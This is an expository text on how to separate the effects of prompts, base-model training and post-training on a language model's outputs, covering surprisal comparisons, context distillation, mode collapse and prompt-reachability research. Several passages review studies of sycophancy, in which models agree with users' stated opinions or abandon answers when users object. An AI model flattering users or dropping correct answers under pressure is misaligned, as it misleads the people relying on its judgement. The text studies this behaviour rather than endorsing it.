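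A model needs a starting context, usually a special token that marks the beginning of a document. After this token, a base model writes the opening of a recipe, a news report, a computer program or any other kind of document in its training corpus, roughly in proportion to how common each kind was. The probability of a sentence after this token is therefore the probability that a document begins with it. A sentence from the middle of a chatbot's answer will have a low probability because few documents begin that way.

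Averaging over many contexts gives a different number, which depends on the contexts included and on whether the analyst averages surprisals or probabilities. Suppose a sentence has a surprisal of 20 bits in one context and 100 bits in another, and the two contexts are equally common. The average surprisal is 60 bits. Averaging the probabilities first and then taking the negative logarithm gives 21 bits, because nearly all the probability comes from the context where the sentence is more likely. Both results are correct, but the second is the sentence's surprisal when the context is unknown.

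Some methods rely on such a baseline. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) scored possible answers by log(P(a | q) / P(a)), which measures how much more probable a question q makes an answer a. This helps when the answers differ greatly in length, and they found it made a significant difference to their results. The score depends on the starting point used to compute P(a).

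Text generated from only the opening token is better evidence about a model's training data than about any particular output. The most probable such text from the base version of Llama 3 8B was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem, followed by the correct letter. Ordinary web pages rarely look like this, which suggests that Meta had included instruction data or test-like questions in a supposedly plain text corpus. Phi-3 produced a question about a command-line tool with a chatbot-style reply. OLMo 1.7 produced a programming question of the kind found on help forums, which fits its developers' account of finishing its training on instruction data. Llama 2 produced something similar. The base version of Mistral wrote a travel article about Tulsa, Oklahoma, and Google's Gemma repeated the opening token endlessly.

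Training on instruction data may not show up in this test. JetMoE's output began with a fragment of a C program, although its developers describe adding instruction data late in training. OpenHermes, a model openly trained on instructions, produced a guide to making a birdhouse. One reason may be that the most probable text is often untypical, like a run of all heads from a coin that favors heads. Many random samples would show the training mixture better.

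The test can also help identify a base model. Several of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-era models, sold under different names, produced the same distribution of outputs when given no prompt, which suggests that they shared a base model or at least a training set.

### Context distillation

The checklist assumes that one can separate the context from the weights. But context distillation, which Askell and colleagues introduced, trains the effect of a context into the weights.

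Askell and colleagues had found that a base model would act as a helpful assistant if its prompt began with fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. But such a long prompt takes up space and computing time whenever the model runs. Training the model on the text of the conversations would not have the same effect. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. When the list is in the prompt, the model gives a probability of almost 1 to 64 coming next. Training on the list instead teaches the model that such lists are common, but doesn't make it likely to begin its next text with 64.

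Context distillation instead trains the model to predict text without the prompt as it previously did with the prompt. The training minimises

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C), p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the procedure in practice. The researchers placed the prompt before many texts, half from the base model's training corpus and half from question-and-answer pages laid out as conversations. They recorded the 50 most probable next tokens that a 52-billion-parameter base model predicted at each position. They then trained models of several sizes to match these predictions without the prompt.

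The distilled model behaves much like the prompted one, though not identically. Askell and colleagues found that the prompt and its distilled version reduced toxic language by similar amounts, especially in larger models. People who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation loses something.

Both training and a prompt help explain the distilled model's polite behaviour. The effect counts as selection because training produced it. If an analyst removes every visible instruction, the politeness will remain, just as a habit learned from rewards would. But the original prompt explains why training favoured those outputs.

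If the original prompt is still available, the analyst can give it to the base model and score the output again. A large drop in surprisal would show that the prompt's effect, which training has stored in the weights, is enough to explain the output.

Yang and colleagues point out that much of the demonstration data for open models comes from advanced commercial models, which have themselves had preference training. If one company's rewards give its model a habit, another company's model can learn that habit from ordinary demonstrations, and the second model's training records will contain no such reward.

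### The dispute over sycophancy in base models

A disagreement that began in 2022 shows why these details matter. Perez and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had language models read a short biography in which the user stated an opinion. For example, the user might be a researcher who thought that work on text generation was going well. The model then had to say whether it agreed with a claim on that subject. A model that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time. Agreement with the user rose steeply with model size, and was about as high without RLHF as after many steps of it. Perez and colleagues found this worrying but perhaps unsurprising, since people who talk to each other online often share opinions.

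If Anthropic's finding was right, a sycophantic answer could be explained without any special training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, whose result Yao and colleagues contrast with Anthropic's, found the finding hard to believe because the prompt contained almost no information about the assistant. A well-calibrated base model should therefore have been unsure whether the assistant would agree with the user.

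In an informal test on a few hundred questions about language research, nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's base model davinci agreed with the user 49% of the time, while the trained model text-davinci-002 agreed 95% of the time. In a more careful run in 2023, davinci agreed 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 agreed 53.5% of the time. Despite its similar name to text-davinci-002, davinci-002 is a newer base model. GPT-4's base model agreed 56.7% of the time in a later run with 1,000 questions. Larger base models were not much more sycophantic than smaller ones.

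A researcher who worked on the Anthropic paper suggested that the two sides had measured different things. Nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer, whereas Anthropic had counted the questions on which it was the more probable answer. A model that gave the agreeing answer a probability of 55% every time would score 55% by the first method and 100% by the second. But when nostalgebraist recalculated the results by the second method, they hardly changed.

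The prompts also differed slightly, in that only Anthropic's ended with the assistant saying "I believe the best answer is". Adding the phrase to nostalgebraist's prompts moved davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%, far too little to close the gap.

Another reader conjectured that Anthropic's "zero-step" model was not a true base model and might already have been through context distillation on the fourteen polite conversations. A large model might infer from those conversations an assistant that agreed with everyone. This was plausible, because *Constitutional AI* (2022) confirms that Anthropic's earlier RLHF models had started from context-distilled ones. However, the direct evidence is against the conjecture. Ethan Perez, the zero-step paper's lead author, had already said that the paper used no context distillation, before RLHF or at any other point. *Constitutional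 AI* also reports that Anthropic's newer models started directly from pretrained ones, because distillation had helped little.

Perez did accept a narrower criticism, that the paper could have attributed the behaviour to the model and the prompt together, because other prompts might give different results. The base model had received only the labels "Human" and "Assistant" around each question, and he described the result as the share of assistants produced by this basic prompt that show the behaviour.

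Later measurements suggest that OpenAI's base models were the exception. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of test on Google's PaLM models. Agreement rose by 19.8% between the base models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, or training on demonstrations of tasks, raised it by 26.0% in the smallest model. When the researchers removed the user's opinion from the prompt, the models no longer favoured the answers that would have matched it, so the opinion in the context was causing the agreement in both base and trained models.

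Yang and colleagues found agreement of 71–72% in the base models of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and 92–94% in the final versions. Most of the rise happened during mid-training in SmolLM3 and during training on demonstrations in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3, the largest increase came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

Over many answers, base rates of 54% and 72% lead to very different results. Suppose a trained model agrees with the user on 95 of 100 questions, and treat the questions as independent. The surprisal of at least that many agreements is about 65 bits at davinci's rate of 53.7%, but about 28 bits at 72%. The trained model looks unusual either way, but an analyst who used the wrong company's base model would misjudge how unusual by 37 bits.

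Yao and colleagues think that much of the wider disagreement comes from using one word for two behaviours. Every base model they tested gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Across ten comparisons between kinds of claim, repeated for each model and dataset, the difference had the same direction in the base and released versions in 196 of 200 cases. Part of the effect came from repetition, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" also raised the probability of B, with between half and all the effect of a professor's endorsement.

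When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, particularly the ones they had been confident about. Every trained model gave in more often than its base model at the same level of confidence. By this account, models already deferred to claims in a prompt before training, but training taught them to back down when a user objects.

This distinction cannot explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models differed, because both were tested with the opinion stated in the prompt. Their training text may have differed, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

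Huang and Cai found that models gave in before any later training in most of their 30 series, which also conflicts with what Yao and colleagues found. This may be because Yao and colleagues challenged answers that the models had chosen themselves, whereas Huang and Cai supplied the verdicts. A base model may be unlikely to defend a verdict that someone else wrote for it. At the end of its first training phase, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the supplied verdict 46% of the time even after a neutral remark, close to the 50% expected by chance.

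Evidence that base models are sycophantic on average also does not show that the base model would have given a particular sycophantic answer. To find that out, the analyst has to score the answer itself. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions a released model would give in on most, beyond what its answers without pressure already predicted. On the moral questions, the base model's pattern of giving in removed at most 15% of the remaining prediction error, whereas the pattern of the released model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85–98% when the pressure was a stated opinion that contradicted the model. Two models from the same base can therefore give in equally often but on different questions.

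## Second step: score the output under both models and both contexts

Once the analyst has the full context and the right base checkpoint, they score the output. Scoring means giving a model the context followed by the finished output, and reading off the probability of each token in the output. The analyst scores the same output four times, under the base model and the trained model, each with a neutral context and with the actual one.

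### The four-cell comparison

Take the 80-bit sentence again, now with a complete set of invented figures that replace the partial ones used earlier.

| Surprisal of the sentence | Neutral context | Actual context |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 bits | 30 bits |
| Trained model | 50 bits | 20 bits |

The prompt and the training together lower the surprisal by 60 bits, from 80 to 20. The share due to each depends on which the analyst adds first. Starting with the base model in the neutral context, the analyst can add the prompt first, which removes 50 bits, and then the training, which removes the last 10. The analyst can equally well add the training first, in which case it removes 30 bits and the prompt removes the other 30.

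| Order of counting | Bits due to context | Bits due to training |
|---|---|---|
| Context first | 50 | 10 |
| Training first | 30 | 30 |
| Average of both orders | 40 | 20 |

The two orders disagree because the effects overlap. The prompt lowers the surprisal by 50 bits under the base model but by only 30 under the trained one. The difference of 20 bits is called the interaction. Comparing the effects of training gives the same difference, since training lowers the surprisal by 30 bits in the neutral context and 10 in the actual one. Either the prompt or the training could have supplied these 20 bits alone, and the analyst attributes them to whichever is counted first.

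Averaging the two orders splits the overlap equally. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and its advantage is that it treats both causes alike. But the equal split is a convention, and the four measurements don't support it over any other. Unless the interaction is zero, there is no single "share due to training", and a claim that training explains a third of the change (20 bits of 60) depends on how the overlap is divided.

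Large effects have to overlap, because surprisal can't fall below zero. If the 50-bit reduction from the prompt and the 30-bit reduction from training had added up in full, the sentence's surprisal would have been 0 bits, and the trained model would have been certain to write it word for word.

An interaction can also have the opposite sign. Suppose developers train a model to answer a certain code phrase with the sentence, and the actual prompt contains that phrase. The base model might give the sentence 80 bits without the phrase and 75 with it, while the trained model gives it 78 and 20. If we count context first, the phrase contributes 5 bits and the training 55. If we count training first, the training contributes 2 bits and the phrase 58. The averages are 31.5 bits for context and 28.5 for training. Neither the phrase nor the training does much without the other, but the averages make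 them look like two separate causes of similar strength, so it's better to report all four original numbers.

Most practical questions need only two of the cells. Someone who wants to know whether the base model could have written the sentence for the same user should look at its score in the actual context. That score is 30 bits, less than the 40 assumed for ordinary text of this length, so the prompt alone is enough to make the sentence unremarkable. A developer who wants to stop the sentence from appearing should start from the deployed system's score of 20 bits. Removing the prompt would raise the score to 50 bits and make the sentence about a billion times rarer. Going back to the base model and keeping the prompt would raise it to only 30 bits, making the sentence about a thousand times rarer.

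### Choosing the neutral contexts

The actual context is recorded, but the analyst chooses the neutral one, and two of the four scores depend on that choice. If the neutral context is an empty page, much of the prompt's apparent effect comes from the information that a user is talking to a chatbot. If the neutral context is the actual prompt with one suspicious sentence deleted, the comparison measures the effect of that sentence alone. Both comparisons can be useful, depending on whether the analyst wants to know the effect of the whole prompt or of one sentence.

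It is sensible to use several neutral contexts and to choose them before seeing any scores. One might leave out the system message, another might replace it with a bland one of similar length, and a third might keep it but ask a different question of the same kind. A paraphrase that avoids the suspicious words is also useful, because it shows whether the wording or the request matters. The base model should be able to respond sensibly in every context, because otherwise the comparison will measure its failure to make sense of the context.

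Suppose four such contexts give surprisals of 72, 80, 85 and 91 bits under the base model, and 44, 50, 66 and 60 under the trained one. The effect of the actual prompt on the base model then ranges from 42 to 61 bits, the effect of training in a neutral context from 19 to 31, and the interaction from 9 to 21. These ranges are more informative than an average. Training contributes 10 bits in the actual context whichever neutral context is used, so that is the figure to rely on when people disagree about what counts as neutral.

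### Choosing the outputs

The four scores for one sentence describe only that sentence, so a claim about a habit needs scores for many outputs from many prompts, reported as the median and spread of each effect. It is better to count prompts than outputs, since fifty answers to one prompt share whatever is peculiar about it. For a habit with many possible wordings, such as mentioning goblins, the analyst can sample answers from each model in each context and compare how often they mention them.

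The scores also depend on which model generated the text. When the outputs come from the trained model in the actual context, the average log-ratio of trained to base probability in that context is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. A typical output of a trained model will therefore show some training effect, even if no reward or demonstration was related to its content.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) showed that whether RLHF raises or lowers the surprisal of a text depends strongly on the text's source. The paper compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with their RLHF versions. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token in human writing, including web pages, news stories, scientific papers and even conversations written to train chatbots. On their own outputs, their most probable next token had an average probability of nearly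 0.9, against well below 0.7 for the base models.

The analyst should therefore compare the suspicious sentence with other sentences that the trained model writes in response to the same prompt. If those also gain about 10 bits per 20 tokens, the suspicious sentence's 10-bit gain is not evidence that training favoured it in particular.

Choosing outputs because they look odd biases the result further. Suppose the training effect is normally distributed across a model's outputs, with a mean of 5 bits and a standard deviation of 8 bits. The largest effect among 1,000 outputs would then be about 31 bits. Someone who picks the strangest of those outputs is likely to get one with an effect near the maximum, because strangeness under the base model is one of the two numbers subtracted to calculate the effect. The odd screenshots that people share online come from a much larger search of this kind.

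An odd output is still a good reason to investigate. The safest procedure is to use it to define a feature, such as any mention of a goblin, and then measure that feature in new, unselected outputs. If only the original output is available, the analyst should at least report how many others someone looked through to find it.

### The text-davinci-002 case

A well-known case from 2022 went wrong in two separate ways. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by a pseudonymous researcher called janus, described the strangely uniform outputs of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model gave nearly the same answer every time, saying that the question has no one answer. It often assigned more than 99% probability to the next token. The older model davinci gave many different answers to the same question.

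Random numbers were a cleaner test. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The model may have been imitating a person, since people are bad at choosing random numbers, so janus tried prompts in which the answerer only reported the result of a fair die. Text-davinci-002's answers were still lopsided, now towards the highest number.

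Janus also varied the context and found that it mattered. An entirely different prompt often changed the favourite number, and a prompt that imitated a Python interpreter session produced a fairly flat distribution. The same code inside a chat flattened the distribution much less. Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the answer about bugs, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense.

Janus attributed all this to RLHF, including in the post's original title, until several credible sources said that OpenAI had trained the model in another way. In a correction at the top of the post, janus recalled discussing the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months without anyone questioning this, and could no longer remember how the assumption had come to be treated as fact.

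OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on demonstrations written by people and on outputs of other models that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said these outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. Outsiders could not check whether any of those models had been trained with RLHF. If some had, text-davinci-002 could have learned to imitate their outputs, so reinforcement learning may have influenced it indirectly.

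Researchers at Conjecture, the company where janus had done the work, then tested text-davinci-003, which really had been trained with RLHF. It did not concentrate on 97 when given janus's prompt. They also compared the models' entropies on four prompts, two from the original post and two new ones that imitated a Python session and a command line. The base model's outputs were not consistently more varied than those of the trained models.

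They also revisited a story prompt about a lawyer hired by an AI system. Janus had been struck that text-davinci-002 kept ending the story with the narrator leaving, which seemed too specific for training to have taught. But davinci often did the same. At a temperature of 0.3, someone left in six of its ten continuations, and three of the others fell into repetition. (A temperature that low would exaggerate any preference.)

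Readers then pointed out that davinci was the wrong base model, because OpenAI had built both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on code-davinci-002. When the Conjecture researchers added code-davinci-002, one of their more striking results disappeared, namely that the supposed base model had by far the lowest entropy on one prompt. Their main finding, that there was no consistent pattern, still held. The comparison by janus had also used davinci, so it mixed the effect of training with the difference between two base models.

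Another reader doubted that entropy per token was the right measure. In one example, a model trained by reinforcement learning ended every story with a wedding party. Its stories might have varied widely from word to word and still all ended the same way. The Conjecture researchers had tried to measure similarity of meaning instead, but gave up because their method scored similar answers as very different.

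The first error in this case was to name the wrong kind of training. Only intermediate checkpoints or the developer's records could have identified the right one. The correction did not make Janus's observations any less valid. The second error was to draw a general conclusion from a few prompts, and learning the true training method did not fix that. Text-davinci-002 clearly favoured 97 on the original prompt, but testing whether trained models in general are less varied than their base models required far more prompts and more models, each compared with its correct base.

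### Random numbers in matched pairs

Later studies supplied much of this. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with four trained versions. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe: one trained on demonstrations, one trained on preferences, and one trained with the full recipe, including reinforcement learning.

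Each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base model's answers were fairly close to uniform, while the trained versions strongly favoured 7. The chi-squared statistic, which measures distance from uniform, was higher for the trained versions by roughly a factor of ten or more. Llama-Instruct was the furthest from uniform, and the version trained only on demonstrations was the closest of the four trained versions. But 7 was also the base model's most common answer, so training may have amplified an existing preference.

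The result weakened when West and Potts asked for ten numbers at a time. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions came closer to uniform frequencies than the base model, with chi-squared values of 18 to 23 against 29. Their frequencies were more even because they avoided repeating a number, as people do when they try to look random. A truly random list of ten usually contains several repeats, and the base model repeated numbers about as often as such a list would.

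Games were a more practical test. In rock paper scissors, the models played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could see their probabilities and pick the best reply. A perfectly random player would break even. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, and the trained versions lost between 21 and 50 more. The gap between the base model and the trained versions was larger in a hiding game, where a random player would finish 71 points ahead. The base model finished 51 points ahead, the version trained on demonstrations finished 6 ahead, and the other three finished between 30 and 38 behind.

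West and Potts also held small poetry contests on four topics. Human judges ranked the base model's best poem first for originality on all four topics, but never for pleasantness. Their overall preferences matched pleasantness more closely than originality. This suggests how training on human preferences could make poems more alike, though three models and four topics are limited evidence.

West and Potts tested the alternative explanation that trained models behave as if their temperature were lower. They raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter trained models until their entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The trained models' numbers were still less uniform than the base model's, because much of the extra randomness went to outputs that weren't valid numbers. This agrees with what janus saw at high temperatures.

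The comparison's weakness is that it changes the context along with the model. The base model received the bare instruction, sometimes reworded to suit a model that continues text, while each trained model received its own chat format. Llama-Instruct also received a system message describing it as an expert at following human instructions. The measured difference therefore includes some effect of context. Context is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, but the study has no cell that would show how much it does explain.

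*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) addressed part of this problem more exactly by computing the probability of every integer directly instead of sampling answers and counting them. This requires adding the probabilities of two spellings of each number, with and without a space in front. It also requires the probability that the model stops after the number. Without this last term, the probability of "1" would include every answer that begins with 1, such as "17".

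Scoring the answer at the wrong position can also ruin a comparison. Qwen3 models normally reason in writing before they answer. The smallest of them began its reply with the token that opens this reasoning 99.97% of the time, and the probability that it began with any valid number was about 6 in 10¹⁵, or 47 bits. If an analyst scored an ordinary answer there, it would look extremely improbable under the trained model. Ansari closed the reasoning section in advance and started each trained model's reply with "Answer: " so that the number had to come next. The base models continued a short list of questions and answers, which also forced a number at that point.

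In all 15 pairs of base and trained models with usable answers, the trained model's answers were less uniform than the base model's. Ansari measured this by the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform. For numbers from 1 to 30, that share can't exceed 0.967. It rose from 0.135 to 0.966 for Google's Gemma 3 4B, and from 0.145 to 0.260 for SmolLM2-1.7B, which changed the least. Cutting off improbable tokens during sampling had little effect at a temperature of 1, so the concentration came from the models themselves.

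Training narrowed every model's distribution, but toward different numbers. Gemma's base model did not particularly favour 17, giving it a surprisal of about 5 bits, but after training the surprisal was almost zero. In Qwen3-1.7B, training raised the surprisal of 17 from about 2.5 bits to roughly 12, while 15 took nearly all the probability. An analyst who knows only that training makes models less random can therefore tell very little about whether it favoured a particular number in a particular model, and still has to score that number.

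In Ansari's data, the most probable answer can also depend heavily on a trivial piece of context. The trained Qwen3-1.7B gave 15 a probability of 0.993 when the reply was started for it, but when it began the reply itself, its most probable answer was 12, at 0.807. Training is better described as making the model nearly certain of some answer, with the opening of the reply helping to determine which one. An analyst who compared only the first result with the base model might conclude instead that training had taught the model to say 15. Ansari's comparison also doesn't hold the context completely fixed, because the base models' prompts contained two worked examples that the trained models' prompts lacked.

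Most of the trained models shared some patterns. In the range up to 30, the base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict, or slightly more, while the trained models chose them at about 6% of that rate. The base models already avoided the lowest and highest numbers somewhat, and the trained models almost never chose them. So training probably explains why a trained model gives 20 a low probability, while the low probability of 1 or 30 is already partly present in the base model.

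The pattern extends to larger models, but for many of them outsiders can test only the trained model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4's most common answer was 73, which it gave only 11% of the time. Neither has a public base model, so nobody outside the companies can measure how training affected these rates.

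### How much training narrows ordinary text

Random numbers are a special case because the ideal answer is known. For ordinary text, Yang, Li and Holtzman (*LLM Probability Concentration*, 2025) measured the "branching factor", which is 2 raised to the power of the average entropy per token in bits. It can be read as the number of plausible next tokens at a typical step. They sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on tasks including exam questions, news writing and stories.

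The branching factor was usually two to five times higher in the base models than in the trained ones. At the start of an answer it could be ten times higher, for example 12 plausible tokens against 1.2. Training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. An earlier study, *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), found a similar reduction when models chose between a few valid options, with entropy falling by an average of 0.50, 0.36 and 1.19 bits on three sets of problems.

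This narrowing lowers the usual surprisal. If ordinary text averages 2 bits per token under the base model, the branching factor is 4, and halving it removes 1 bit per token. Ordinary text of 20 tokens would then have a surprisal of about 20 bits under the trained model instead of 40. In the four-cell example, the sentence's 20 bits under the trained model would be average. Its excess surprisal therefore has to be measured against a separate baseline in each cell.

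The context also had an effect that did not depend on training. As a model writes, its branching factor tends to fall, apparently because each new token depends on more of the model's own text. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and trained models. A surprising document or tool result in the middle of a conversation could similarly make odd continuations more likely, without any training to favour them.

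To explain how training produces the narrowing, they hypothesized that the base model already has narrow, predictable ways of continuing, and that training mostly steers it into them through a few stylistic words such as "Sure". They tested this by having the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, with the trained 8-billion-parameter version supplying a word whenever the base model's most probable next token had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early in the answer. The base model's branching factor then fell, which they take as support for the hypothesis.

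On this evidence, a change of context can reproduce at least part of what training does, as it did when researchers started a base model's mathematics answers with "Alright,". In this experiment, however, a trained model chose the supplied words for each question, at the points where the base model was unsure, rather than someone typing a fixed phrase in advance. So some of the effect of training entered through the context. In the four-cell table, the experiment would count as a context effect on the base model, even though producing that context required a trained model.

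Yang and colleagues also examined which stage of training narrows a model's output, a question janus had got wrong. They found that no stage was responsible for most of the narrowing in every case. For OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, training on demonstrations reduced the branching factor on a story-writing task by 42.3%, and preference training reduced it by 20.5%. With 13 billion parameters the order was reversed, at 14.9% and 25.6%. In a third set of models, demonstrations reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35, and then either reinforcement learning or a simpler preference method reduced it to 2.17. So it's not very surprising that text-davinci-002 could become so repetitive without RLHF.

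Entropy per token can miss the kind of similarity seen in the wedding-party example. Li and colleagues adjusted the sampling so that base and RLHF models used a similar variety of short phrases, then drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. In the RLHF model's answers, the most common run of ten words appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt on average, and about a quarter shared a run of 25 words. Almost twice as many RLHF answers as base answers shared a ten-word run. The RLHF answers varied mostly in the text between these shared passages. A sentence that appears in most of a trained model's answers to one question may be part of a learned outline for that question, and may have little to do with other questions.

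When one result contradicts all the others, it makes sense to check the set-up first. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tested how well models' entropy matched their surprisal on real text. Instruction tuning seemed to worsen the match in Llama 3 but improved it in the other model families. The researchers suspected that the tokeniser was misconfigured, rather than that training had really affected Llama 3 differently.

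### When a comparison finds no effect

Contrary to most of these studies, Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that the familiar style of AI writing doesn't come from instruction training or RLHF. The paper counts 24 features of style, such as headings, bullet points and the phrase "delve into", in 17 models' answers to 15 essay-like prompts. Many of these features were far more common in the answers of both base and trained models than in a large sample of human text. The differences between base and trained models were not statistically significant.

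Only eight of the 17 models form matched pairs, which leaves four comparisons. The average overuse of the features changed by −14% in Llama 3.1 8B, +138% in Mistral 7B, +174% in Llama 3.2 3B and +1,194% in OLMo 1B. These mostly large increases weren't statistically significant because the measurements varied so much, but the test couldn't rule out a large effect, so it isn't evidence of no effect. The trained version of OLMo used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human sample, and if the average weights all 24 features equally, headings alone account for more than four-fifths of OLMo's average. The Mistral comparison isn't a true pair because it uses version 0.3 of the base model and version 0.2 of the trained one.

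Mahapatra attributes much of the apparent oddity to the request, which makes it an effect of conditioning. Training corpora contain every kind of document, but users mostly ask chatbots for explanations, and explanatory documents have more headings and lists than novels or conversations do. The base model Llama 3.1 8B had the study's highest rate of "delve into", which fits this account. But as the odd outputs of Llama 3's base version suggested earlier, the training corpus may have contained a good deal of chatbot writing, which could also explain the rate.

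The study can't test the explanation properly because its reference is a general sample of human text, which amounts to using the average of all documents as the neutral context. Human essays on the same 15 topics would be a fairer reference. If the base models' overuse of headings and stock phrases largely disappeared when compared with those essays, the prompts would explain it. Researchers could then be much more confident that training caused any overuse that remained in the trained models.

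## Third step: search for a context that would produce the output

To score an output in its actual context, the analyst needs a record of that context, which is often unavailable. A screenshot may show only the answer, or the developer may keep the system message secret. In other cases the record is available, but someone argues that the base model would have written the same thing given a different prompt. In both situations, the analyst has to look for a context in which the base model would plausibly have produced the output.

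### Reachable outputs

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, used control theory, the branch of engineering behind steering systems such as autopilots, to study this. They start with a fixed opening text and let an operator place a prompt before it. An output is reachable from that opening if some prompt makes the model produce it when the model always chooses its most probable token, as it does at temperature 0. The operator may not write the output for the model.

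The experiments used three open base models: Falcon-7b and Llama-7b, with 7 billion weights each, and Falcon-40b, with 40 billion. The openings came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and were 8 to 32 tokens long in the main test. The target was always a single token, and an automatic search looked for prompts of at most 10 tokens.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
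|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model found likeliest | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

Each percentage is the share of targets that the search reached. The true-next-token test used 5,000 openings for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The second row is based on 25 openings (10 for Falcon-40b), and the third on 616 pairs of opening and target.

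Among the tokens that the search reached, the model's original ranking hardly predicted how long the prompt had to be. Some of the lowest-ranked tokens became the model's first choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Surprisal was little better as a predictor, except that tokens with initially low surprisal never needed the longest prompts.

A low probability in a neutral context therefore does not rule out a short context that produces the token. In the version of the 80-bit sentence where a single token accounts for 42 of the bits, a few words earlier in the context might be enough to make that token the model's first choice.

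The search missed more than half of the evenly drawn targets, even though it could put any ten tokens in the prompt, so we can't assume that some short prompt would have worked. But a failed search doesn't prove that no such prompt exists. The Falcon models have a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, which allows about 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of ten tokens, and a search can try only a tiny fraction of them. Longer prompts might also have helped, since in the true-next-token test the share of unreached targets fell by a roughly constant factor with each token added to the prompt.

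Reachability is also stricter than an explanation needs. In the four-cell example, the sentence had a surprisal of 30 bits in its actual context, or 1.5 bits per token. A token with a surprisal of 1.5 bits has a probability of about 35%, so another token may well be more probable. The model might therefore have written something else at temperature 0, even though the prompt explains the sentence.

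Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs of a single attention layer are unreachable. An attention layer computes weighted averages of vectors, some from the prompt and some from the fixed text. If the fixed text shifts the result away from the desired one, the prompt has to offset that shift. The largest shift it can offset depends on the number of prompt tokens, the size of their vectors and how strongly the layer's weights can amplify them. If the shift exceeds this maximum, no prompt of that length can produce the desired result. In the simplified form of the theorem, the maximum grows in proportion to prompt length.

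The theorem is about vectors inside one layer, but a real model has many layers with other operations between them, and its final output is a choice of words. An output that the theorem does not exclude may still be unreachable. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) presents the two approaches as complementary, since a successful search sets a lower bound on what prompts can achieve and a theorem of this kind sets an upper bound.

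### Longer outputs and newer models

Bhargava and colleagues left multi-token outputs, conversations and written reasoning to future work. A whole sentence is a much harder target than a single token. At temperature 0 each prompt leads to exactly one output, so ten-token prompts can produce at most 2¹⁶⁰ different texts. With the same vocabulary there are about 2³²⁰ texts of 20 tokens, so nearly all of them are unreachable with ten-token prompts. But nearly all of them are also gibberish, so we can't tell from the count whether a particular sensible sentence is reachable.

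*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for learned prompts, the numerical prefixes that prompt tuning produces. The limit also applies to text prompts, because a learned prompt can do anything that a text prompt of the same length can. Prompts of a given length can elicit every possible text only up to a certain length, which grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt. Beyond that, the share of possible texts they can elicit falls exponentially as the texts get longer.

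They tested the prediction on models from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families, with up to 3 billion weights. For each target text, they fitted a learned prompt and checked whether the model then reproduced the text exactly. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B and prompts of one to five vectors, the success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. That length grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Passages from books could be longer than random strings of tokens and still be reproduced, probably because the model can predict much of a natural passage without help from the prompt.

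Even after several refinements, the theoretical limit was about 5 to 11 times the measured one. Prompts that the fitting did not find may reach some texts in that gap. Meyer and colleagues also derive a limit that holds for prompts of any length, but it rests on a further assumption about how finely a model can distinguish its inputs. The length it gives is astronomically large, so the limit is irrelevant to a 20-token sentence. They note that if no prompt can produce a text at temperature 0, no prompt can give it a probability above 50%, though random sampling could still produce it.

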